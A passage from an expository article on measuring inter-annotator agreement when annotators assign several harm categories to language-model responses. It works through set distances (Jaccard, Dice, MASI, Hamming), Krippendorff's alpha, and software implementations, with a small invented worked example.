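# Agreement coefficients for annotators who assign several harm categories to one model response

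## The annotation task and the form of the data

Companies and research groups that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to read the models' responses and label what is harmful in them. The labels help to train filters that block harmful text and to estimate how often a model produces it. Because people differ in these judgements, projects have two or more annotators read at least some of the same responses, then summarize their agreement in a single number, called an agreement coefficient. The best-known coefficients come from studies in which each item received exactly one label.

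Harm annotation often requires more than one category per response. For example, a response can threaten one person and reveal another person's address, and an annotator who notices both will select two categories. Each annotator therefore produces a set of categories for each response, and measuring agreement means comparing these sets.

### Several harms in one response

The annotator reads a prompt and the model's response to it, then ticks every harm that applies on a fixed list, the category list. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had ten people do this independently for each item in their test data, which contains both user prompts and model responses. Their list has fifteen entries, including malware, unauthorised legal advice and, at the end, "none of the above". In other projects, annotators first judge whether the text is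 safe and choose categories only if it is not. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) uses this order with three language models as the annotators. Each model labels the text safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, names the violated categories from a list of fifteen. In the first phase, the project accepted a label only when all three models agreed on both safety and categories, as they did for 20,133 texts.

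Whatever the order of the questions, an annotator's answers about one response produce a tag set, which is the set of harm categories the annotator assigns to that response. The set is empty if the annotator finds no harm.

A tag set can contain several tags because one response can involve several harms, as in this invented example. A user wants a former business partner to drop a lawsuit. The model suggests finding out which school the partner's children attend, and drafts an anonymous letter that names the school and threatens the partner with a beating if he continues. Violence applies because the letter threatens a beating, crime because intimidating the other side in a lawsuit is an offence, and privacy because the plan depends on finding out where the children go to school. An annotator who ticks all three does so because all three apply, not because of uncertainty about which one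 fits.

If the form allows only one tick, two annotators who both see all three harms may choose differently, one ticking violence and the other privacy. They are then recorded as disagreeing completely, even though they read the response in the same way. Conversely, an annotator who noticed only the crime and one who noticed all three harms may both tick crime and are then recorded as agreeing.

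Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, include this effect in a formal model of ratings. They start from the set of answers that a rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. Lapses of attention can change that set, and a rater who may give only one answer must then pick from the changed set. Picking adds more variation, and the single answer carries less information than the set did. Their sets hold rival answers that a rater finds reasonable, such as both "yes" and "no" to whether a text is toxic. This is not quite the same as several harms being present together, but the picking step works the same way in both cases. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual validation method led to a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for the effect.

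Kou and colleagues took an existing set of prompts labeled with one harm category each and had annotators add all the others that applied. The counts per category shifted clearly, most of all for hateful or violent content and for physical harm. They also point out that if a prompt involves both illegal activity and child exploitation but is labeled only with the first, a classifier that correctly finds both is marked down. Single labels persist because of cost, and even their own training data keep only the most salient category for each item.

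### Tag sets and rows of yes/no decisions

All calculations from here on use one small example. Annotators A and B have read six responses, R1 to R6, and labeled them using five harm categories: violence (V), hate (H), crime (C), privacy (P) and self-harm (S). R3 could be the letter to the business partner, where A overlooked the privacy harm and B did not count the threat as violence.

| Response | A's tag set | B's tag set | A's decisions on V H C P S | B's decisions on V H C P S |
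|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | V, C | V, C | 1 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 |
| R2 | H | H, V | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 |
| R3 | V, C | C, P | 1 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 |
| R4 | S | S | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 |
| R5 | P | C | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| R6 | empty | empty | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

The right-hand columns show the same data with each annotation as a row, which has a 1 for each category the annotator ticked and a 0 for each one left blank. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, set out the task this way and treat the absence of a label as information. A joint omission occurs when both annotators give a 0 to the same category for the same response. There are many joint omissions here because the two annotators ticked 15 of 60 possible boxes.

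Converting a row of zeros and ones to a set of tags is trivial. Converting a set back to a row requires the category list, since a set containing violence and crime becomes a row with three zeros if the list has five categories and thirteen zeros if it has fifteen. It also requires the assumption that the annotator considered every category and rejected the ones left blank. Menzner and Leidner allow the full list to be used in an agreement calculation only when this assumption holds.

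People given a tick-all list may not always consider every entry on it. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, asked students the same questions in two formats, one that told them to tick whatever applied and one that required a yes or no for each entry. Across sixteen comparisons, the students marked an average of 4.1 options per question in the tick-all format and 5.0 in the yes/no format. In the web surveys, they took about two and a half times as long over the yes/no format. Students who completed the tick-all lists quickly also favoured entries near the top. In eight of the ten questions where the researchers reversed the order, the first three positions drew significantly more ticks from these students than the last three. A later review by Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues (2015), *Yes–no answers versus check-all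 in self-administered modes*, estimated that the yes/no format increases endorsement by a factor of 1.42.

These students were answering questions about sports teams and campus food, and trained annotators with guidelines may well be more thorough. But the students' lists had nine to fifteen entries, about the length of a typical harm taxonomy. If both annotators stop reading halfway down, the remaining boxes stay blank in both records and look like shared judgements that those harms are absent. If only one stops, the records disagree for a reason that has little to do with how either annotator would judge the response.

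Smyth and colleagues note that a blank box on a tick-all form may mean that the option does not apply, that the respondent is undecided, or that the respondent overlooked it. With a yes/no question for each category, a blank can only be a missing answer. Annotation projects that use tick-all forms do not record which of the three meanings a blank has, so no statistic can recover it later.

An annotation is missing when the annotator never received the response, skipped it, or left one of the yes/no questions unanswered. An empty tag set, by contrast, records a decision that the response contains no harm on the list. If B had never opened R6 and the software had filled the gap with zeros, the table above would look the same, and it would show a match on R6 that never took place. Menzner and Leidner warn against this coding for that reason. The remedy is to compare only the decisions that annotators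 made. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case with four observers and twelve items in which 7 of the 48 possible values are missing. One of the remaining 41 is the only value for its item and can't be compared with anything, so the calculation uses the other 40.

Calculating agreement requires the individual annotations, but datasets often keep only a merged label, usually the majority decision in each category. Merging can create a set of tags that no annotator chose. If one annotator ticks violence and crime, another ticks crime and privacy, and a third ticks violence and privacy, each category gets two of the three votes and the merged label contains all three categories.

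### Agreement and correctness

No calculation on such a table can show whether the ticks are right. R4 might be advice to parents on recognising the signs of self-harm, in which case perhaps neither annotator should have ticked anything, but their ticks would still match perfectly. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a standard survey, treats agreement as a precondition for showing that annotations capture the truth. If annotators are inconsistent, some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. If they are consistent, they may still be wrong, because two annotators can share a prejudice.

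The make-up of an annotation team matters because annotators who overlook the same harm will all leave its box blank, and their agreement will be high even though they are wrong. Kou and colleagues recruited sixteen annotators, all men from the same country with a background in machine learning. They argue that the task is objective and driven by categories, which keeps bias small. That is not very reassuring, since the members of such a group may all tend to miss some form of harassment.

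Checking whether labels are correct requires a second source of judgement. For *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023), Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI had in-house auditors relabel a sample for each harm category: ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired, and ten to which the current classifier gave a probability above 50%. They then scored the annotators against the auditors with the F1 score, which combines the share of the annotators' ticks that were right with the share of real cases they found. The simple rate of matching labels was of little use because some harms were very rare. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, so an annotator who never ticked that box could still match the auditor almost everywhere. The auditors' labels are also judgements, so the audit depends on how accurate they are.

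Disagreement need not be a mistake. A's and B's tag sets for R3 are each partly right, and on other responses two careful people may reasonably differ about what counts as violence. A coefficient counts both cases as disagreement.

### Observed disagreement, expected disagreement and alpha

Krippendorff's alpha, developed for content analysis, is the coefficient best suited to sets. It requires a set distance, which is 0 for identical tag sets and 1 for tag sets with nothing in common. There are several ways to define the distance for sets that partly overlap. The observed disagreement is the average set distance between annotators who judged the same response. With two annotators and no missing annotations, this is the mean of one distance per response. With more annotators, it is an average over pairs, weighted so that each annotation has the same total weight regardless of how many others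 judged the same response.

Some of the match between annotators would arise even if they paid no attention to what they were reading. The expected disagreement is the average set distance that a stated model of chance would produce. In the version that Krippendorff gives, the model is a shuffle: put all the annotations in one pool, ignore which response each belongs to, and average the distance over all possible pairs. Then

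alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement).

Alpha is 1 when annotators never disagree, 0 when they disagree as much as randomly paired annotations would, and negative when they disagree more than that.

The correction for chance can be large. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers sort ten items into 0 and 1 and agree on six, so they differ 40% of the time. Because 14 of their 20 values are 0, random pairs drawn from those values would differ only 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095, barely above the chance level of 0.

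Annotation studies more often use kappa, which expresses the same idea in terms of agreement: observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by 1 minus chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label. Fleiss' kappa takes any fixed number of annotators and pools their label frequencies, and with one label per item it is nearly identical to alpha. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) stress in *Measuring agreement among several raters* that both require mutually exclusive categories. Fleiss' formula needs every item to receive as many labels as there are annotators. In the worked example that should be two, but R1 has four and R6 has none. One can still apply the formula by treating every possible tag set as its own category, which gives 32 categories with five harms and 32,768 with fifteen. But all disagreements then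 count the same, which Artstein and Poesio regard as a serious limitation of kappa in general. Hate against hate-and-violence (R2) would count as much as privacy against crime (R5). Alpha avoids this because it can use any distance that is zero for identical values. The drawback, which Artstein and Poesio also note, is that different distances yield different alphas for the same annotations.

The simplest way to treat the worked example is to ignore the categories and label each response safe or unsafe, counting any non-empty tag set as unsafe. A and B both label the first five responses unsafe and the sixth safe. This gives a pool of ten unsafe labels and two safe ones, so two labels drawn from the pool at random would differ 30.3% of the time. Alpha is 1 because A and B agree on every response.

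Yet A and B gave different tag sets to three of the six responses. On R2, both chose hate, but B also chose violence. On R3, they agreed on crime but not on the other tags. On R5, both found harm but chose no category in common. They therefore disagree on half of the responses when whole tag sets are compared, but on only 5 of 30 decisions in the yes/no form. Which figure better reflects their disagreement depends on how large a difference each of the three mismatched pairs represents.

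## Distances between two sets of harm categories

The three mismatches in the worked example are of different kinds. On R2, one set contains the other ({H} lies inside {H, V}), on R3 the sets partially overlap, and on R5 they have no categories in common. Set distances differ mainly in the value they assign to a partial match.

### Five distances and their values

Exact-match distance is 0 if two tag sets are identical and 1 otherwise. It gives no credit for partial overlap, so all three mismatches count as 1.

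Hamming, Jaccard and Dice distance are all based on the number of categories that only one of the two annotators ticked. R2 has one such category (violence), R3 has two (violence and privacy) and R5 has two (privacy and crime). Hamming distance divides this number by the length of the category list, which is five here. Jaccard distance divides it by the number of categories that at least one annotator ticked. Dice distance divides it by the sum of the two sets' sizes, in which a shared category counts twice. For R2, the Hamming distance is therefore 1/5, the Jaccard distance 1/2 and the Dice distance 1/3.

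The usual formulas for Jaccard and Dice distance start from the shared categories instead, which comes to the same thing. If X and Y are the two sets, |X ∩ Y| is the number of categories they share and |X ∪ Y| is the number in either, then

Jaccard distance = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Dice distance = 1 − 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|).

The fraction in the Jaccard formula is the Jaccard similarity. MASI distance, whose name stands for Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items, multiplies that similarity by a factor M before subtracting it from 1:

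MASI distance = 1 − M × |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they partly overlap, and 0 if they share no categories. On R2 the similarity is 1/2 and M is 2/3, so the distance is 1 − (1/2 × 2/3), or 0.667. On R3 the similarity and M are both 1/3, so the distance is 1 − (1/3 × 1/3), or 0.889.

| Distance | R2: H / HV | R3: VC / CP | R5: P / C | Observed disagreement, R1 to R6 |
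|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| MASI | 0.667 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.426 |
| Jaccard | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.361 |
| Dice | 0.333 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.306 |
| Hamming | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.167 |

The last column is the sum of the three distances divided by six. R1 and R4 match exactly. R6 counts as a match by convention, because the Jaccard, Dice and MASI formulas all give 0/0 for two empty sets.

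The first four rows would be in this order for any data, apart from ties. MASI distance is at least as large as Jaccard distance because M never exceeds 1. Dice similarity equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so Dice distance is never larger than Jaccard distance, and the two always rank pairs of sets in the same order. Hamming distance can't exceed Jaccard distance, but it can exceed Dice distance when the tag sets are large compared with the category list. Dice distance doesn't necessarily produce the highest alpha, because a lenient distance also lowers the expected disagreement.

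Exact match becomes a very strict criterion as the number of categories grows. Suppose two annotators agree on each category 95% of the time, independently of the other categories. With fifteen categories, they would assign identical sets to only 46% of responses.

Hamming distance has the opposite weakness, because it counts every joint omission as a match. If the list had contained ten more categories that neither annotator ever used, the observed disagreement would have dropped from 0.167 to 0.056, even though A and B's judgments were the same. Alpha would not have changed, because the expected disagreement would have dropped by the same factor. Hamming distance also gives R3 and R5 the same distance, 0.4, although A and B both chose the crime category for R3 but chose no category in common for R5.

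Dice distance violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The distance from {V} to {C} is 1, but going through {V, C} gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Alpha does not require the triangle inequality, so this violation is no reason to avoid Dice distance here.

### Where MASI came from

MASI grew out of work on coreference, the task of marking which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. In a dialogue about trains, "engine E2" and a later "it" may refer to the same engine. Passonneau (2004) wanted to apply standard reliability statistics to this task, but they require one value per annotator and unit, and coreference annotations did not come in that form. According to Artstein and Poesio, Passonneau's solution was to use the whole set of expressions that an annotator linked together as the value for each expression in it. Two such sets can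 agree in part, so Passonneau added a distance between them: 0 if they are identical, 1/3 if one contains the other, 2/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 1 if they have nothing in common.

A distance that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was necessary because annotators rarely find every mention of a thing. In an experiment by Artstein and Poesio, almost none of the 18 annotators did. When they labeled each expression only with the earlier expression that the annotator had linked it to, Fleiss' kappa was 0.628. When they used the full set of linked mentions, kappa fell to 0.480, because it counted sets that differed by one forgotten mention as complete disagreements. Alpha with Dice distance rose from 0.656 to 0.691 with the same change.

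This also makes it plausible to treat containment as a milder disagreement than partial overlap. If one annotator is careful and the other forgets to mark a few categories, the second set will lie inside the first without contradicting it. When each set has a category that the other lacks, one annotator's forgetfulness can't fully explain the difference.

However, the four-step distance ignores the sizes of the sets. A set of two expressions inside a set of twenty gets the same distance, 1/3, as a set of nineteen inside it. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, accounted for size by multiplying the Jaccard coefficient by a factor M, which is 1 minus the four-step distance.

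The data for that paper came from the evaluation of summaries. Annotators compare several summaries of the same documents and group phrases that express the same content into summary content units. These units form a model called a pyramid, which evaluators can use to score new summaries by people or machines. Passonneau compared five pairs of pyramids that annotators had built independently for document sets from a 2003 summarization evaluation. She argued that no level of agreement is sufficient for every purpose, and that researchers should check agreement against independent evidence, such as whether the annotated variables are significantly related to other phenomena.

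Harm annotation is closer to a third task, in which annotators choose from a list written by someone else. Passonneau, Habash and Rambow (2006) studied a project of this kind at six sites in *Inter-annotator Agreement on a Multilingual Semantic Annotation Task*. Up to ten annotators read English translations of news articles from Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. For each noun, verb, adjective and adverb, they selected one or more concepts from Omega, a large catalogue of meanings. Because the labels were sets, Passonneau and colleagues measured agreement with a metric that allows for partial matches. Agreement was best on the part of Omega that came from WordNet, an established dictionary database, and the results suggested that annotators learned a great deal early in the project.

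The choice of distance can change alpha noticeably. On the coreference data from the 18 annotators, Artstein and Poesio got 0.642 with Jaccard distance, 0.654 with Passonneau's four steps and 0.691 with Dice distance. In another study, annotators marked the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to, and the researchers treated each stretch as a set of words. Alpha was 0.45 with Jaccard distance and 0.55 with Passonneau's or Dice distance. The expected disagreement was close to 1 for all three, so almost all of the difference came from the observed disagreement. A reader who sees 0.55 in one paper and 0.45 in another cannot tell which annotators agreed more without knowing the distances.

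### Containment and partial overlap in harm tags

With harm tags, missed harms can explain partial overlap as easily as containment. Suppose two annotators would agree about every harm if it were pointed out, never tick a wrong category, and each notice any given harm with probability 0.8, independently of the other. On a response with three harms, their sets will partly overlap about 10% of the time, with each annotator catching something the other missed. With five harms, this happens about 30% of the time. MASI penalizes these cases more than containment although the cause is the same, and the extra penalty falls most often on the responses with the most harms.

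Multiplying by M can reverse the order that Jaccard gives. If two annotators choose {V} and {V, C}, their Jaccard similarity is 1/2. If another two choose {V, C, H, P} and {V, C, H, S}, it is 3/5, so the large sets are closer by Jaccard. After multiplication by M, the similarities become 1/3 and 1/5, and the small sets are closer. Dice distance gives the same order as Jaccard (0.333 for the small sets and 0.250 for the large ones). Hamming distance gives the same order as MASI, because the annotators disagree on one category in the small sets and two in the large ones.

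Two partly overlapping sets always have a MASI similarity below 1/3, however many categories they share, while a subset with at least half of the larger set's categories always has a similarity of at least 1/3 to that set. {V} and {V, C} therefore have a higher MASI similarity than any two partly overlapping sets, even two that share thirteen of fifteen categories and each contain one of the other two.

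That ordering suits a safety team that wants to know whether its annotators read responses in compatible ways. If A repeatedly chooses subsets of B's sets, A probably has a higher threshold for ticking a box or stops reading the list too soon, and clearer instructions or a yes/no question per category may be enough. If one annotator sees a privacy harm where the other sees self-harm, the team has to reread the response and find out what each annotator had in mind. The ordering also suits a team that settles disputes by keeping every harm that anyone ticked. Combining {V} and {V, C} gives a set that one annotator chose, while combining the two sets of four gives a set of five that neither chose.

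A team that trains a separate filter for each category has different needs. It gets three agreed positive labels and two disputed ones from the two sets of four, but only one of each from the small sets. The larger sets are more useful to this team, and they also have a smaller Jaccard distance.

MASI is also a poor choice if the main worry is overlooked harm, because an overlooked harm shows up in the data as one set containing the other. If one annotator ticks violence and the other ticks violence and self-harm, the first may have missed a risk to a person's life, yet MASI assigns the smallest distance possible for two different sets of these sizes. Jaccard distance is easier to defend for harm annotation in general because it makes no assumption about why the sets differ. A team that prefers MASI should be able to explain what containment means in its own data.

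### Making some categories count more

None of the five distances takes account of which category is in dispute. Overlooking a suicide risk costs the same as overlooking an instance of mild profanity, if the list includes both. A weighted Jaccard distance changes this by giving each category a weight and adding up weights instead of counting categories:

weighted Jaccard distance = 1 − (weight of the shared categories ÷ weight of the categories in either set).

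If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary Jaccard distance. The Jaccard distance function in the Python library graphicle lets the user supply a weight for each element and uses 1 by default.

If a team gives violence three times the weight of any other category in the worked example, the observed disagreement over all six responses rises from 0.361 to 0.425. On R2, the only category both A and B chose is hate, which has a weight of 1 out of a total of 4, so the distance rises from 0.500 to 0.750. On R3, the only category they both chose is crime, with a weight of 1 out of 5, so the distance rises from 0.667 to 0.800. The distance on R5 stays at 1. If the team had tripled the weight of crime instead, the distance on R3 would have dropped to 0.400, because A and B both chose crime, and the observed disagreement would have been 0.317.

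The same annotations can therefore show higher or lower agreement depending on which harm the team calls severe. Severity is a matter of policy, so the annotations cannot determine it. It is sensible to fix the weights before calculating agreement and to publish the unweighted figure next to the weighted one.

Weighted Jaccard distance also ignores severity where it matters most, when the two annotators have no category in common. The distance is then 1, whatever the weights. For example, if one annotator finds no harm, the distance is 1 whether the other ticks only violence or only privacy.

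A weighted Hamming distance avoids this by dividing the total weight of the disputed categories by the total weight of the whole list. With a triple weight for violence, the list weighs 7. If one annotator ticks only violence and the other ticks nothing, the distance is 3/7, or 0.429. If the only tick is for privacy, the distance is 1/7, or 0.143. The distances for R2, R3 and R5 become 0.429, 0.571 and 0.286. R5 is now the mildest disagreement of the three because it does not involve violence. However, joint omissions count as agreement again, and they count most for severe categories that both annotators left blank.

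No weighting can distinguish a missed harm from a false alarm. A set distance is the same in both directions, so B's extra tick for violence on R2 adds the same disagreement whether A overlooked a threat or B imagined one. A team more concerned about misses than false alarms needs reference labels, such as those from an audit, to tell them apart. Category weights also can't express that two particular categories are easy to confuse, which requires a distance that uses the structure of the taxonomy.

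### What software computes

Many projects calculate alpha with the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), an open-source Python library. *Source code for nltk.metrics.agreement* (Lippincott) makes the distance an optional setting. The default is binary_distance, which returns 0 for equal labels and 1 for unequal ones. When the labels are tag sets, this is exact-match distance and produces exact-match alpha. Toloka's *crowdkit.metrics.data._classification.alpha_krippendorff*, a function for crowdsourced labels, has the same default. On the worked example, both would give an observed disagreement of 0.500, the highest of the five figures. Neither program issues an error when the user omits the distance, so a paper that reports "Krippendorff's alpha" for harm tags without naming a distance may well be reporting the exact-match version.

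In *Calculating IAA outside of Inception*, Abu Ahmad (2023) asked a forum for help because NLTK gave no partial credit when one annotator chose labels 1, 2, 5 and 6 for a document and another chose 2, 4 and 5. The Jaccard distance between these sets is 0.6. The replies recommended converting the data to yes/no decisions, which measures something different. Abu Ahmad could have kept the sets by passing NLTK a different distance function, such as Jaccard.

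Lippincott's code needs each tag set to be in a Python format called frozenset, as elgesto elge (2015), in *How to calculate krippendorff alpha with MASI distance*, learned with other users' help after lists, ordinary sets and tuples had failed. Under Jaccard or MASI distance, a single empty tag set on a response with two annotators stops the alpha calculation with a division by zero, because the code also compares each tag set with itself. Alpha and weighted kappa apply the chosen distance to both observed and expected disagreement. The functions for ordinary kappa and the closely related Scott's pi apply it only to observed disagreement and estimate chance agreement from identical sets. With a lenient distance, these two coefficients come out too high because they credit annotators for partial matches without allowing for the partial matches that chance would produce.

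The distances are in a separate module. *Source code for nltk.metrics.distance*, by Loper, Bird and Lippincott, includes Jaccard and MASI but not Dice. The module also has a function called presence, which compares two annotators' decisions about a single category. It returns 1 when the decisions match and 0 when they differ. This is the reverse of a distance, so using it as one gives a meaningless alpha.

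NLTK's current MASI function follows the definition given above, except that it rounds the M values 2/3 and 1/3 to 0.67 and 0.33. This harmless rounding changes the distance for R2 from 0.667 to 0.665 and for R3 from 0.889 to 0.890. Abydos, a library for comparing strings, appears to use exact thirds, because its documentation has an example with a MASI similarity of 0.111, which is the similarity exact thirds give for R3.

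Older results may differ because a 2009 version of the module, *Distance Metrics* by Loper, Bird and Lippincott, used the name MASI for a formula with no factor for containment. It divides the number of shared categories by the size of the larger set and subtracts the result from 1. R2 and R3 both get 0.5, so the formula doesn't capture the distinction for which Passonneau designed MASI. NLTK had adopted the current formula by February 2021. A copy of its tests that NetApp (2021) published has a MASI distance of 0.868 for the sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, which fits the current formula, whereas the 2009 formula gives 0.5.

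Artstein and Poesio define MASI in yet another way, as the product of the four-step distance and the Jaccard distance. The libraries instead multiply the two similarities and subtract the product from 1. This makes the libraries' version stricter than Jaccard, while Artstein and Poesio's is more lenient.

| Formula under the name MASI | R2 | R3 | R5 | Observed disagreement, R1 to R6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
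| 1 minus the product of similarities | 0.667 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.426 |
| NLTK, current version | 0.665 | 0.890 | 1 | 0.426 |
| NLTK, 2009 version | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Product of distances, as in Artstein and Poesio | 0.167 | 0.444 | 1 | 0.269 |

NLTK's calculation of Krippendorff's alpha has also changed. Its *ChangeLog* records a fix to alpha in version 3.2.2 (December 2016) and lists alpha again among the changes in version 3.4 (November 2018). Comparing a new MASI figure with an old one therefore requires either the formula and the version number, or the original tag sets to recalculate both.

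## The disagreement expected by chance

Two annotators who tick boxes without reading the response will still sometimes choose the same categories, and this happens more often the more boxes they tick. If both pick at random from a list of five, they match 20% of the time when each picks one category and share at least one category 70% of the time when each picks two. The table also shows the average Dice similarity (1 minus the Dice distance) and the same figures for a list of fifteen.

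| Categories each annotator picks | At least one shared, list of 5 | Average Dice similarity, list of 5 | At least one shared, list of 15 | Average Dice similarity, list of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 7% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.40 | 26% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.60 | 52% | 0.20 |

A project could therefore raise its raw similarity just by telling annotators to tick every category that might apply. These figures also assume that all categories are chosen equally often. If most ticks go to two or three common harms, random sets overlap more often than the table shows. Alpha corrects for this overlap, but the result depends on what one assumes about random annotation.

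### Shuffling whole tag sets

Ordinary alpha puts all the tag sets in one pool and pairs them at random. In the worked example, the pool holds twelve sets: {V, C} three times, {S} twice, the empty set twice, and {H}, {H, V}, {C, P}, {P} and {C} once each. Twelve sets form 66 pairs. The two sets are identical in 5 of these pairs, overlap in part in 12 and have no category in common in 49.

For each distance, the expected disagreement is the average over the 66 pairs. Under exact-match distance, the five identical pairs count as 0 and the rest count as 1, so the average is 61/66, or 0.924. Under Dice distance, the 49 pairs with no category in common still count as 1, but six of the partial overlaps count as 1/2 and the other six as 1/3. The total is 49 + 3 + 2 = 54, and the average is 54/66, or 0.818.

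| Distance | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.500 | 0.924 | 0.459 |
| MASI | 0.426 | 0.884 | 0.518 |
| Jaccard | 0.361 | 0.848 | 0.574 |
| Dice | 0.306 | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| Hamming | 0.167 | 0.385 | 0.567 |

Switching from exact match to Dice distance lowers the observed disagreement by 39% but the expected disagreement by only 11%, which raises alpha. Dice distance gives partial credit for partial overlaps, which make up two of A and B's three mismatches but only 12 of the 61 mismatches among random pairs. A lenient distance could lower alpha in data where most real mismatches share no categories.

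Hamming distance gives by far the lowest observed disagreement but only the third-highest alpha, because the blank boxes that make A and B look similar also make random pairs look similar. A random pair with no category in common has a distance of 1 under the other four definitions, but an average distance of only 0.44 under Hamming. Hamming therefore gives no credit for A and B's partial agreement on R3. Both annotators ticked crime, but their distance of 0.4 is slightly worse than the random average of 0.385. Under Dice, their distance is 0.5, much better than the random average of 0.818.

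None of the 66 pairs matches an annotation with itself. Krippendorff (1992), in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis*, explains that this is a deliberate correction for small samples, and that coefficients without it, such as Scott's pi, underestimate reliability when there are few data. Including self-pairs in the example would lower the expected Dice disagreement from 0.818 to 0.750 and alpha from 0.627 to 0.593. With a thousand annotations, the correction changes the expected disagreement by only 0.1%.

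### Keeping the set sizes and redrawing the categories

Shuffling only produces tag sets that some annotator chose. In the example, no random annotator can choose {V, P}, because neither A nor B did. Krippendorff's 1992 paper on data in which observers assign several values to one unit holds instead that the expected disagreement must reflect how the values could have combined by chance. The resulting coefficient, multi-valued alpha, keeps the sizes of the observed sets but draws new contents for them. It leaves the observed disagreement unchanged.

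For unordered sets of categories, the paper uses Dice distance. If P(q) is the proportion of annotations with q tags, the expected disagreement is

expected disagreement = Σ P(q) × P(r) × D(q, r),

where the sum runs over all pairs of sizes q and r, and D(q, r) is the average distance between a random set of size q and a random set of size r. The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the proportion of annotations of each size. In the example, 2 of the 12 sets are empty, 5 have one tag and 5 have two.
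2. Count the ticks for each category. There are 4 for violence, 2 for hate, 5 for crime, 2 for privacy and 2 for self-harm, which makes 15.
3. Give every possible pair of sets a weight, so that common categories come up more often. A category with n ticks contributes a factor of n if it is in only one of the two sets and n(n − 1) if it is in both, because the same tick can't serve twice. The pair {V} and {C} has a weight of 4 × 5 = 20, the pair {V} and {V} a weight of 4 × 3 = 12, and the pair {V} and {V, C} a weight of 4 × 3 × 5 = 60.
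4. For each pair of sizes, use these weights to average the distance. For two single tags, the weights add up to 210, of which 38 belong to identical pairs. D(1, 1) is therefore 172/210, or 0.819.

The next table shows the complete example. An empty set has a distance of 1 from any non-empty set and 0 from another empty set.

| Sizes of the two sets | Probability | Average Dice distance | Contribution |
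|---|---|---|---|
| Both empty | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
| One empty, one not | 0.278 | 1 | 0.278 |
| One tag each | 0.174 | 0.819 | 0.142 |
| One tag and two tags | 0.347 | 0.756 | 0.262 |
| Two tags each | 0.174 | 0.630 | 0.109 |

The contributions add up to 0.792, so alpha is 1 − 0.306/0.792 = 0.614. The third column again shows that larger random sets are closer together.

The gap between 0.614 and the 0.627 from shuffling comes almost entirely from the treatment of small samples rather than from the redrawn combinations. The 1992 formula draws the two sizes independently, as if the same annotation could supply both, while shuffling never uses an annotation twice. If both models draw with replacement throughout, the expected disagreement is 0.750 for shuffling and 0.751 for redrawing, and alpha is 0.593 in both cases.

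Krippendorff and Craggs (2016), in *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data*, developed a coefficient of this kind for texts with several interpretations and wrote that there had previously been no practical way to measure the reliability of such data. Drake (2026), in *Krippendorff's Alpha for Multi-Valued Data*, documents mvalpha, an R package that implements their method. Users enter NULL for an empty tag set and NA for a missing annotation.

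The results from mvalpha include the set sizes in the data, a matrix of distances between sets and a matrix of their probabilities. The 1992 formula uses these same quantities, which suggests that the 2016 version has the same structure. However, the manual does not give the formula, and a different small-sample convention would be enough to change the second decimal place of alpha in data as sparse as the worked example. The package includes the example data from the 2016 paper, so anyone who writes their own program can compare results. An older program, mvn-Alpha, which Krippendorff developed for multi-valued nominal data, can be downloaded from the Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page.

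Long category lists can make the calculation slow. Five categories give 32 possible sets and about a thousand ordered pairs of sets, but fifteen categories give 32,768 sets and more than a billion pairs. The formula needs only the set sizes that occur in the data. If no annotator ticks more than three of the fifteen boxes, 576 sets and about 330,000 pairs remain, which any computer can handle easily. But a single annotator who ticks eight boxes on one response adds 6,435 sets. To speed up the calculation, mvalpha moved its main function to parallel C++ code in June 2026, and its *NEWS* (2026) reports a considerable gain.

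For all the distances discussed here, a program can compute the expected disagreement with less computation by not listing the sets. These distances depend only on the sizes of the two sets and the number of categories they share, and each weight is a product with one factor per category. The program can go through the categories one at a time and keep a running total for each combination of the two sizes and the overlap.

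### Overlapping diagnoses in psychiatry

Psychiatrists faced the same problem decades ago, because one patient can have several disorders. *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) describes the solutions that Kraemer proposed in 1980 and Mezzich and colleagues proposed in 1981, and gives formulas for them. Mezzich and colleagues used data from 30 child psychiatrists, who each diagnosed three of 27 cases. Three or four psychiatrists diagnosed each case, each giving up to three diagnoses from a list of twenty.

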